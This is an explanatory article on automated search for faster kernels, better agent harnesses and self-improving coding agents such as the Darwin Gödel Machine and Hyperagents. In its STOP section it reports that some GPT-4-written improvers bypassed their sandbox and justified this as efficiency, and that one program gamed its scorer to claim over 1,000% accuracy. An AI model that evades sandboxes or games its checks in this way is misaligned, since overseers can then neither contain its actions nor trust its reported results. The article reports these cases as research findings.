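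Kernel search would be useful even if it produced correct kernels of only average speed, because a model can't run entirely on a chip if even one of its operations lacks a kernel for that chip. Meta may then have to send the data through separate servers first, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds when it has less than 100 to rank the ads. An expert takes two to eight weeks to write a kernel for a new chip, and Meta's models use over 200 operations just to prepare their input data.

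MTIA poses a further difficulty because it is proprietary, so publicly available language models haven't learned to program it. KernelEvolve gets around this by putting relevant parts of the chip's manuals into the prompt. The models that write the kernels include Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Meta's own.

Meta also tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 problems from Stanford that range from single operations to whole models. The company says that every kernel the system generated was correct and faster than the PyTorch version. With a perfect score, the pass rate can't distinguish this system from a better one, and it doesn't measure how much faster the kernels were. The Meta team warns that such benchmarks use standard operations on inputs of fixed size, while the inputs in its products vary constantly.

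AMD, Amazon and Cognition AI, which makes coding agents, have also built systems for this problem. Meta's team calls them research prototypes that aren't ready for production, but it is judging other companies' work, and some of the systems may have developed further since.

### AlphaEvolve's customers

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 and to all cloud customers on July 9, 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026), Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius present results from more than a dozen organizations. Only a few of the projects involve AI infrastructure.

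Klarna, a payments company, says it doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines and produced a better model after testing nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. The search rewrote the model's architecture, so this gain isn't comparable with that of a faster kernel, which performs the same calculation in less time. Pebble used AlphaEvolve to improve a formula that predicts how fast models will run on GPUs, and reports that the formula's prediction error fell by 56%.

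Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, ran AlphaEvolve's kernels on its Frontier supercomputer and tested them for speed and accuracy. In its statement, the lab called the work "an encouraging first step" but didn't say how much faster any kernel became.

These accounts show that other organizations can use AlphaEvolve, but not how often it succeeds. Google chose which accounts to publish, and a customer whose search found nothing would be unlikely to appear in a product announcement.

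According to Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*, the product's add-ons for coding assistants support only Python, and Google has not yet validated them for improving several sections of code at once. These limits seem important given the results of the encryption project. A customer who gives AlphaEvolve one small function might speed up that function without speeding up their product, as happened with polynomial multiplication.

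### Tests by other researchers

The closest outside parallel to the Borg result is a small experiment in *Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025), which used a DeepSeek model to evolve a rule for placing virtual machines on servers and tested it on real records from Huawei's cloud. After 300 rounds, which took seven or eight hours, the new rule clearly beat BestFit, a standard method that chooses the fullest server with room. It also beat BestFit in situations that the search had not used.

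This result, obtained with a different model and another company's data, supports the general claim that a search can find better scheduling rules, but it doesn't confirm Google's figure. The main test used only 50 virtual machines, the rule never ran in a working data center, and BestFit is probably easier to beat than the formula Google was already using. *CodeEvolve* includes a more direct comparison with AlphaEvolve, but on algorithm problems rather than infrastructure.

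Google has published its scheduling formula, so other cloud companies could test it on their own records. Good results would suggest that the formula is useful beyond Google. If it did badly, that would be only weak evidence against Google's 0.7% figure, because AlphaEvolve fitted the formula to Google's particular mix of jobs and machines.

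## How does an AI system search for a better agent harness?

A harness is harder to judge than a kernel, which performs one calculation and can be evaluated fairly completely with a timer and a correctness check. The effects of a harness unfold over a long run. A rule about what to keep in the prompt at turn 2 can cause a failure at turn 30, and the final score doesn't show the connection. Recent systems therefore use a coding agent as the proposer. A coding agent is a model with tools for reading files, running commands and editing code, so it can investigate why an earlier harness failed before it writes the next one.

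### From prompts to whole harnesses

ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), which Hu, Lu and Clune released in 2024, was an early system in which one agent designs others. Its "meta-agent" writes each new agent as a program and draws on an archive of its earlier designs. Prompt optimizers do a narrower job. In GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues released in 2025, a model reads the record of a run, reflects on what went wrong and rewrites the prompt, leaving the rest of the harness unchanged.

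Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues released in March 2026, lets an AI system edit the whole harness. It first scores a few existing harnesses. In each round, the proposer (Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6) looks through the folders of earlier candidates with ordinary search commands and writes two or three new harnesses, each a single Python file. A short test rejects any file that doesn't load. A separate program runs the rest on the search set and adds their code, scores and traces (full records of each run) to the folders.

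Unlike AlphaEvolve, Meta-Harness has no rule for picking which program to edit, so the proposer can build on any earlier candidate or start again. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. It returns every harness that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and context, the amount of text the harness adds to the model's prompt. Someone who pays by the token might reasonably choose a less accurate harness that adds less context. In one search, the returned harness that added the least context reached 40.1% accuracy with about 5,400 characters, and the most accurate reached 48.6% with about 45,500.

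Testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far too many for a single prompt, so the proposer has to choose which files to read. In a search on command-line tasks, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round, about 40% of them code and 40% traces. Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier optimizers worked with 100 to 30,000 tokens per step.

To find out whether all this reading helped, they ran the search on a text-classification problem with three levels of access:

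| What the proposer could read | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

These scores come from the search set, so luck inflates the right-hand column. The median is more trustworthy because nobody picked that candidate for its score. Full traces raised the median by 15 points, while summaries barely raised it. A summary has to leave out details before anyone knows which ones will matter. However, Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of task and one proposer.

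### How good were the harnesses?

In the classification experiment, a frozen open-weight model from OpenAI received labeled examples one at a time and then had to predict criminal charges, diseases or the starting materials of chemical reactions. On held-out tests, the discovered harness averaged 48.6% with 11,400 tokens of context. The best earlier harness, a hand-designed one called ACE, averaged 40.9% with 50,800 tokens. Putting all the examples in the prompt nearly matched ACE's score, at 40.8%, with 12,300 tokens, so the discovered harness used only slightly less context than this simpler method.

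The gain in accuracy is more convincing, although it varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% on criminal charges but fell from 16% to 14% on chemistry. The winning harness lists every possible label, shows one relevant example of each, and then places similar cases with different labels side by side. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

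In the mathematics experiment, the model could consult a library of about 535,000 solved problems, and the search looked for a good way to choose examples from it. After 109 candidates, it found a program that sorts problems by subject and applies a different rule to each subject. On 200 new olympiad-level problems, this program raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, compared with using no library.

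Lee and colleagues call all five models held out, but they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness. This mistake doesn't inflate the average gain, because that model gained only 3.0 points while the other four gained about 5.1 on average. The comparison with simpler methods matters more. A keyword search of the same library gained 3.4 points, and a standard search by meaning gained 4.0, although it made two of the five models slightly worse. The harness's lead of 0.7 points over search by meaning is too small to count for much on 200 problems.

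The third experiment used the same 89 command-line tasks, from TerminalBench-2, for both the search and the final scoring. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the discovered harness solved 37.6% of them, against 35.5% for the best earlier harness. A search could easily gain that lead of about two tasks by selecting a candidate that scored well by chance. With Claude Opus 4.6, the discovered harness solved 76.4%, the second-best result for that model on the public leaderboard. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the top result, 81.8%, from its published code.

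This search started from a hand-built harness that solved 64.4% of the tasks. The first two candidates each fixed a suspected bug and added an instruction telling the agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer noticed that both included this instruction and concluded from the traces that agents had been deleting files they still needed. It then tested the bug fixes without the instruction and got 63.3%, which supports that diagnosis.

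Three more repairs, all plausible, also lowered the score. For the seventh candidate, the proposer left the existing code unchanged and added a step before the agent's first turn. The new step adds to the prompt a list of the files, programming languages and memory available on the machine. Agents usually spend their first two to four turns finding this out. The change took about 80 lines of code and became the main feature of the final harness, which did better than its starting point on 7 of the 89 tasks.

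### Where to spend the testing budget

Running the agent is usually the largest expense in the search. On GAIA2, a benchmark in which an agent acts as an assistant on a simulated smartphone, one run takes about 20 model calls and 550,000 input tokens. When Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted Meta-Harness to GAIA2 in *AutoSaddler*, every candidate harness had to attempt 140 tasks. They designed their own system, also called AutoSaddler, to test fewer candidates in full.

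AutoSaddler's proposer studies failures on a small batch of training tasks, edits the harness and tries the batch again. The edit goes on to a development set of 65 tasks only if the score rises. Each round uses six runs on training tasks, so an edit that fails this first test takes 6 runs and one that passes takes 71. On GAIA2, 20 of 39 edits passed, for a total of about 1,500 runs. Trying every edit on all 140 tasks would have taken 5,460.

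The first test is so small that it lets through many bad edits, so the search needs the second one too. Park and colleagues repeated the search without the development set. The resulting harness solved 50.0% of 112 held-out tasks, compared with 51.5% for the starting harness and 60.7% for the full system's harness. Searching with small batches alone therefore did not improve on the starting harness.

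AutoSaddler raised the success rate on all 300 held-out GAIA2 tasks from 53.0% to 62.0%. A second, independent search gave a slightly smaller gain on the 112 tasks where Park and colleagues tested it. In the same comparison, GEPA reached 54.6% and Meta-Harness 53.2%, but Park and colleagues had to adapt both methods to the benchmark, and researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own. Self-Harness, a related system from 2026, also works from an agent's failures, making limited edits and checking each one before keeping it.

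*HARNESSFLOW* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests only 15 new candidates, but runs each one five times on every validation task. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, that means 500 runs per candidate and 8,000 in total, counting the starting harness. The first and last harnesses cost 17 or 18 cents per test task. If the others cost about the same, the search used around \$1,400 of model time, plus the cost of the proposer.

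With 15 attempts, the choice of which harness to edit next matters a great deal. HarnessFlow arranges its candidates in a tree, with each new harness attached to the one it modifies. It takes the five highest scorers and picks harness $i$ with probability

$$\pi_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/\tau}} \;+\; \varepsilon\,\frac{1/(1+d_i)}{\sum_j 1/(1+d_j)}$$

Here $q_i$ is the validation score of harness $i$, and $d_i$ is the number of times the search has built on it. The first term favors high scores, as FunSearch's rule does, and the second favors neglected candidates. Hong and colleagues set $\varepsilon$, the weight on neglected candidates, at 0.35. They set the temperature $\tau$ from the amount of noise in the scores, so that differences small enough to be luck have little influence.

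Suppose one harness scores 0.75 and already has three children, while another scores 0.73 and has none. With $\tau = 0.02$, the first harness would have a 73% chance of selection based on scores alone, but has a 55% chance under the combined rule.

The combined rule averaged 79.3% on tests across three benchmarks, compared with 73.9% for choosing by score alone and 73.7% for favoring neglected candidates alone. The published error ranges come from testing the finished harnesses several times, not from repeating the searches, so one lucky search could account for part of the difference.

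HarnessFlow raised the average score across six benchmarks from 58.6% to 69.5%. Meta-Harness reached 65.5% with the same number of candidates. It did much worse in Park and colleagues' tests, where it barely improved on the starting harness for GAIA2 and fell below it on a bug-fixing benchmark. One possible reason is that Hong and colleagues ran every candidate five times, including those of Meta-Harness, which reduced the role of luck in choosing the winner. But the two studies used different models and had no benchmark in common, so this is only a guess.

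In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) searched for a more efficient harness rather than a more capable one. They started with Pi, an open-source coding agent, and 152 ideas for reducing its token use. Each promising idea got its own search, and any changes an agent made to the code running that search were discarded at the end. Other systems let an agent keep such changes. A candidate had to keep performance within a tolerance the researchers had fixed in advance and improve at least one measure of efficiency. The whole project used 535 test environments and more than 3,000 runs.

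The four changes that survived make up SoL-Pi. On EdgeBench, a benchmark of 51 long tasks, SoL-Pi cut the cost of running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from \$1,339 to \$894, but the average score also fell, from 44.8 to 42.0. The pattern was almost the same with Claude Opus 5, which the search had never used. On another benchmark, SoL-Pi solved 15 of 63 tasks, compared with 18 for Pi. Liu and colleagues call the performance "comparable", which is fair only for users who would accept slightly worse performance to save a third of the cost. The test was not entirely independent, because 11 of the 51 EdgeBench tasks had helped decide which candidates to accept.

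Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes a smaller search that used the Meta-Harness loop to improve an agent that drafts legal documents with a frozen open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Testing each candidate harness cost roughly \$120 to \$160, partly because a second model graded the documents against long lists of criteria. The 22 evaluations cost about \$3,000 in total. A new harness replaced the current best only if it scored at least one point higher, a margin just above the remaining noise in the scores.

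| System | What it edits next | Runs per candidate | Size of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | Whatever the proposer chooses | The whole search set | About 60 candidates |
| AutoSaddler (GAIA2) | A mix of earlier harnesses | 6, then 65 more if the score rises | 39 edits |
| HarnessFlow (SWE-bench Verified) | A weighted draw from the top five | 500 | 15 candidates |
| Hugging Face's legal agent | The current best | 72 | 22 candidates |
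| SoL-Pi | A separate line for each idea | Varies | 152 ideas, over 3,000 runs |

### Which edits help a bug-fixing agent?

The edits that helped Shah and Kathrotia's small bug-fixing agent dealt with long files and untested changes. HarnessFlow found somewhat different edits on SWE-bench Verified, where its starting harness was already much stronger. Of the four edits in the winning line of descent, one let the agent look up the project's past changes, one handled incompatible versions of the programming language, one let the agent retrieve code by function or variable name, and one shortened very large patches before submission.

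Together, these edits raised the validation score from 67.6% to 79.2%. On 200 held-out bugs, the score rose from 67.1% to 75.4%, so most of the gain carried over, but about three points did not. Each edit was added on top of the earlier ones, and Hong and colleagues warn that the score change at each step doesn't measure what that edit would do alone. Searching a project's history is fair only if that history stops before the real fix.

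Some edits suit one kind of project better than others. AutoSaddler improved a bug-fixing agent, with a Python project for training and two projects in other languages for validation. On held-out projects, the agent's success rate rose by 17.4 points on Ansible, which is also in Python, 5.5 on a Go project, and 2.4 on a TypeScript project. Ansible accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 9.6-point average gain. With only one held-out project per language, the larger gain in Python could be a coincidence, but a developer working in TypeScript has little reason to expect the average gain.

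Code edits seem safer than text edits. Park and colleagues sorted AutoSaddler's edits into changes to executable code and changes only to text, such as prompts, tool descriptions and reminders. Both kinds repaired a similar share of failing tasks (55% for code and 58% for text), but text edits broke 17% of the tasks that had been working, compared with 8% for code edits. An instruction in the prompt applies to every task, including those it was never meant for. One reminder, attached to a tool the agent used constantly, lowered the development score to 33.8%, compared with 67.7% for the best harness found up to that point.

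Proposers still tend to edit text. When Park and colleagues removed the rules that steered AutoSaddler toward different kinds of edit, 91.5% of its changes were to wording. With the rules in place, new tools passed the first test 83% of the time and changes to the agent's main loop passed 71% of the time, the highest rates of any type of edit. However, those percentages are based on very few edits, since tools, loop changes and infrastructure changes together made up only about a quarter of the total.

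Poor file handling lowered the legal agent's scores. Its tool for writing files replaced the old contents instead of adding to them, so when the model saved a long document in parts, only the last part remained. One candidate harness reassembled the parts from the record of the run, which raised the share of criteria met by one compliance manual from 46.5% to 92.1%. The largest single gain of the search came from putting finished documents where the grader looked for them.

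On 100 held-out tasks, the share of criteria met rose from 63.4% to 80.1%, and the share of tasks with every criterion met rose from zero to 5%. These gains are more in delivering legal work than in legal reasoning, but delivery matters to clients too, since a contract is of little use to a client who receives only its last page.

Retries and final checks don't always help. In the TerminalBench-2 search, the two bug fixes without the cleanup instruction left the score one task below where it started. One of those fixes was a safeguard against turns in which the agent issued no command. The original harness also made agents confirm that they had finished, but any command they ran before confirming canceled the confirmation. Some agents solved the task early and then spent 15 to 40 more steps rechecking it. The score still fell when the cancellation was removed, although the change looked like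 an obvious repair.

In SoL-Pi, changing a tool worked better than adding an instruction. Pi often edits a file and then uses a separate turn to test it. The proposer first added a prompt instruction to combine the two steps, but the agent followed it unreliably. The proposer then added an optional "follow-up command" to the editing tool, so that one request could change the file and run the test. On EdgeBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, this change alone cut token use by 12%, and the average score rose from 44.8 to 46.7.

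## Can an agent rewrite the code that improves it?

In the Meta-Harness searches, Claude Code wrote every new harness. It had more records to read by the last round, but its own code and weights hadn't changed, so it was no better at writing harnesses. If the agent could also edit itself, an early improvement might help it make later ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines.

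### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. His paper *Gödel Machines* takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with axioms, statements it treats as true. They describe its hardware, its own code, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function that measures how well it is doing. Part of the program, the proof searcher, works systematically through possible proofs. When it finds a proof that some rewrite would increase expected utility, the machine makes that rewrite. A rewrite can change any part of the code. In a later overview, *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber notes that it could even destroy the proof searcher.

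The proof also has to show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for a better rewrite, so Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal. But the guarantee depends on the axioms, and the machine can't use an improvement whose benefit it can't prove.

That rules out nearly every change to a practical agent, even one as simple as raising the bug-fixing agent's turn limit. To prove in advance whether this would help, the machine would need axioms, which no one has, for deriving what the language model would write in the extra turns on bug reports that nobody has filed yet.

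### STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) replaced proof with testing. Its "improver" is a short program that takes code and a way to score it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. Since the improver is also code, it can take itself as input.

To do so, it needs a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues give each improver $I$ a set $D$ of programming tasks and average the scores of the programs it returns:

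$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big), \qquad I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

Each task has a scoring function $u$ and a starting solution $s$, and $L$ is the language model. The equation on the right shows the recursive step, in which the current improver takes its own code as input and tries to raise $\hat{u}$.

One task was to find a hidden pattern in strings of bits when some of the labels were wrong. With GPT-4, average performance on held-out examples of this task rose over the first few rounds. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it fell. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and the damaged improver then wrote the next version.

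Zelikman and colleagues also took an improver that had done well after four rounds with GPT-4 and tested it on five new tasks. It beat the original improver on all five. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, its programs scored 75.1%, while the original improver's programs scored 21.2%. The smallest gain was from 20.6% to 22.1%.

Some of the self-edits removed limits that the researchers had set. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 revised improvers, and about 42 of them appeared to bypass the sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. Comments in the code gave reasons for this, such as efficiency. In another case, a program returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring function reported an accuracy of more than 1,000%.

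Zelikman and colleagues don't regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself never changes.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) had a complete coding agent edit its own code and kept an archive of the agent's versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) relies on the idea that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself.

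The search began with one simple agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It could run commands, view whole files and overwrite whole files. In each round, the system chooses parents from the archive with probability

$$p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{\sum_j s_j h_j}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is agent $i$'s benchmark score and $n_i$ is its number of children that can still edit code. A high score raises $s_i$, and each working child lowers $h_i$.

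Suppose the archive contains two agents. Agent A has a score of 50% and four working children, while agent B has a score of 40% and no children. Then $s$ is 0.5 for A and about 0.27 for B, so A would have a 65% chance of being selected on scores alone. But $h$ is 0.2 for A and 1 for B, which makes their weights 0.1 and about 0.27 and lowers A's chance to 27%.

Next, another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement as a feature request. The parent then implements it in a copy of its own code. Because o1 also sees the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, it might have passed on answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign that agents had memorized solutions.

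The new agent then attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent attempts another 140 if it solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two. A 60-task test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs about \$350, so only the most promising agents take the full test.

The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the main run, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that did worse than their parents, and a search that discarded such versions would have ended that lineage.

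### What the DGM achieved

One run on SWE-bench Verified lasted 80 iterations over about two weeks and cost about \$22,000. On subsets of the benchmark, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best agent could view selected lines of a file and replace a specific piece of text. It could also make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

The 50.0% comes from tasks that also guided the search. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, gives a better idea of how much of the gain carries over to new tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

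Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the search could only build on its latest working agent, so one bad edit held back every later agent. It ended with the same Polyglot score it started with. The version that always edits the highest-scoring agent copies the approach of the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), another 2025 system. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as the first fully self-referential coding agent, because the same agent does the coding tasks and edits its entire codebase.

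Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The other versions have no published error ranges, so it's hard to say how much of the difference between the middle rows and the top row is due to chance. Removing the archive has a much larger effect.

The improved agent sometimes worked well with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the share rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot.

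Other transfer tests were less encouraging. The Polyglot agent, which had used o3-mini for its test tasks, beat the original by only 1.3 points when both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 1.2 points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues say these results show that the improvements generalize across models, which is a generous reading of such small gains. The gains may have been small because the search had fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

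Newer models have replaced all of these models, and the scores are low by current standards. In the HarnessFlow experiments, for example, the starting harness solved 67.1% of held-out SWE-bench Verified bugs before any search.

The DGM could change its agent's tools and workflow, but not the models' weights, the rules for the archive, the formula for choosing parents, or the instructions o1 followed when deciding what to improve. Zhang and colleagues mention that an agent might one day rewrite its own training script, but they didn't try this.

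### Choosing parents by their descendants

The DGM's formula treats an agent's score as a sign of how good its descendants will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the score is often misleading, because a high-scoring agent can produce poor descendants and a mediocre one can start a line that keeps improving.

Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine or HGM, judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It pools their test results:

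$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity, where a clade is an agent and its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 12 of 20 tasks and its two children pass 5 and 4 of 20. Another agent passes only 9 of 20, but its children pass 12 and 13. The first agent has the better score, 60% compared with 45%, but its clade has passed 21 of 60 tasks (35%), while the second agent's clade has passed 34 of 60 (57%). HGM would usually choose to edit the second agent.

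The choice is partly random. HGM draws a plausible success rate for each clade, given its results so far, and edits the agent whose clade has the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it can still get the highest draw. Over time, the draws increasingly favor the clades with the best records.

HGM also allocates tests differently. The DGM tests each new agent on a full batch of tasks as soon as it is created, even if the agent keeps failing. HGM assigns one task at a time and can switch to an older agent that looks more promising. At the end, it chooses an agent based on both its success rate and the number of tests behind that rate, so an agent is less likely to win because of a few lucky tests.

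On SWE-bench Verified, HGM found a better agent than the DGM did, and the DGM used 2.38 times as much computing time. Wang and colleagues then took an agent that HGM had developed with GPT-5 mini and switched it to the larger GPT-5. On SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, it matched the best officially checked agents designed by people.

The paper also proves that if a system knew the true CMP of every agent, it could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources. HGM only estimates CMP, so the theorem supports measuring descendants but doesn't guarantee that HGM's edits are beneficial.

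### Making the improver editable

The DGM depends on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own code, which makes little sense outside coding. An agent that became better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily become better at editing its own software. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a task agent to do the work and a meta agent to edit the code. Both belong to one program, called a hyperagent, and the meta agent can rewrite any part of it, including itself.

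The initial meta agent gets almost no guidance beyond an instruction to modify any part of the code, and it can look at earlier test results. This replaces the DGM's fixed step in which o1 decided what to improve. The meta agent can change its own prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The evaluator, the tasks, the language model and the total number of rounds stay fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments, although it differed slightly from the DGM's.

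The researchers ran each experiment five times and reported the median. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. They were no better at coding than the original DGM, which had reached 30.7% from a higher starting point, but they came close without its coding-specific instructions.

In the paper-review experiment, the agent read AI research papers and predicted whether conferences had accepted them. Its accuracy on held-out papers rose from zero to 71%, compared with 63% for a reviewing agent designed by people. The initial score was zero because the agent didn't give its answer in the required format. Random guesses in that format would have been correct about half the time, so the agent's judgment improved by much less than 71 points.

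In the robot experiment, the agent wrote reward functions, the formulas that tell a learning system which behavior to reinforce, and a simulated four-legged robot trained with each one. During the search, the goal was to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a formula that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The score increased from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 from directly rewarding height. Hyperagents almost always found formulas that made the robot jump, while other methods often got stuck on formulas that made it stand tall.

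The original DGM had a median score of zero on both the paper and robot tasks. After people rewrote its fixed instructions for these tasks, it scored 59% on papers and 0.348 on robots. Hyperagents scored higher on both, but neither difference was statistically significant. The result still suggests that an editable meta agent can replace that manual rewriting.

Hyperagents also added tools for managing their own search. One wrote code to track scores across generations. Another kept notes on earlier attempts, including a reminder that one version of its paper reviewer was accurate but too harsh, and a plan to combine it with a more balanced one. When a later version accepted 94% of papers, the hyperagent noted that the previous edit had overcorrected.

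### A better agent or a better improver?

A search can produce a much better agent without any agent getting better at making improvements. Only a better improver counts toward recursive self-improvement.

The DGM's rise from 20.0% to 50.0% and its tests with other models measure the final agent. The version in which the original agent wrote every edit is more relevant here. It reached only 39.0% with the same kind of archive and the same number of rounds. Agents that had improved themselves also seem to have made fewer edits that broke the program. In the full DGM, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent wrote every edit.

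The full DGM cost about \$22,000 to run, compared with \$10,000 for this version, so part of its lead may have come from extra computing rather than better editing. The share of working agents is harder to explain by extra computing, but producing code that runs is a low standard for an improver.

HGM's measure doesn't separate the two explanations either. An agent's descendants inherit its code, so if that code includes a good search tool, they may all score well even if none is better at self-editing.

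STOP tested the improver more directly by giving its original and revised versions the same starting solutions to five new tasks. The revised version produced better programs, so it had become better at improving other code. But Zelikman and colleagues caution that an improver can get better at these tasks without getting better at improving itself.

Hyperagents came with a more thorough test. Zhang and colleagues call the measure improvement@k, or imp@k:

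$$\text{imp@}k = \text{score}(\text{best new task agent}) - \text{score}(\text{starting task agent})$$

A meta agent gets up to $k$ attempts to produce a better task agent and can't change itself during the test. The researchers pick the new agent that does best on validation tasks, then score it on separate test tasks. They used $k = 50$ and had the task agents grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, which the earlier searches had not included.

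| Taken from an earlier hyperagent search | Median imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, which had been developed on paper review and robot tasks. This is good evidence that the search had produced a better improver that could work on an unfamiliar task. In a similar test, meta agents from the customized DGM had a median imp@50 of zero.

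The size of the gain is somewhat misleading. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were again in the wrong format. With four possible grades, random guesses in the right format would have scored about 25%. The original meta agent usually failed to fix the format in 50 attempts, so it is a weak baseline.

The advantage also shrank in a longer search. When meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, hyperagents that started from the earlier search reached 64.0% and those that started from scratch reached 61.0%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Experience from other tasks seems to have sped up early progress without clearly raising the final score.

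Improving a strong starting point was harder still. In another run, an experienced meta agent raised the accuracy of ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grading system, from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark.

Hao Wu and colleagues conclude in their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that existing systems can, in limited settings, improve how they produce later updates, but that nobody has shown reliably accelerating self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues say much the same about hyperagents. Their imp@50 test compares the original meta agent with one later version from each search, so it can show that the meta agent improved but not whether the improvement accelerated. Researchers could test for acceleration by taking meta agents from several points in the same search and giving each the same task agent and budget. If improvement were accelerating, the gains in imp@k would grow from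 one point to the next.

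## How much of the gain survives fair comparison?

A harness may score higher after a search because it is better, but the gain can also come from chance, overfitting to one benchmark, or using more compute per task. In 2026, several research teams tried to separate these causes. On some benchmarks almost none of the gain remained, while on others the new harness still did better on tasks the search had never used.

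### How a search rewards luck

In the earlier example of 60 equally good candidates that each tried 20 bugs, luck alone lifted the best score from 40% to about 65%. More tasks make this bias smaller. With 50 independently drawn tasks, the standard deviation of each score is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 50}$, or about 6.9 points, and the highest of 60 such scores is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the true rate, or about 56%. For $n$ harnesses with pass rate $p$ and $T$ tasks each,

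$$\text{average best score} \approx p + m_n \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}$$

where $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With 200 tasks instead of 50, the best score would be about 48%. With 50 tasks but only 10 harnesses, it would be about 51%.

Most searches score every harness on the same tasks, which makes the bias smaller. An easy set of tasks then raises all the scores together, so only the randomness of each run can bias the best score. If every harness solved half of the 50 tasks 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the true rate would still be 40%, but the best score would average about 53%. If each task were always or never solved, there would be no bias. But using the same tasks for every harness doesn't stop a search from adapting to those particular tasks.

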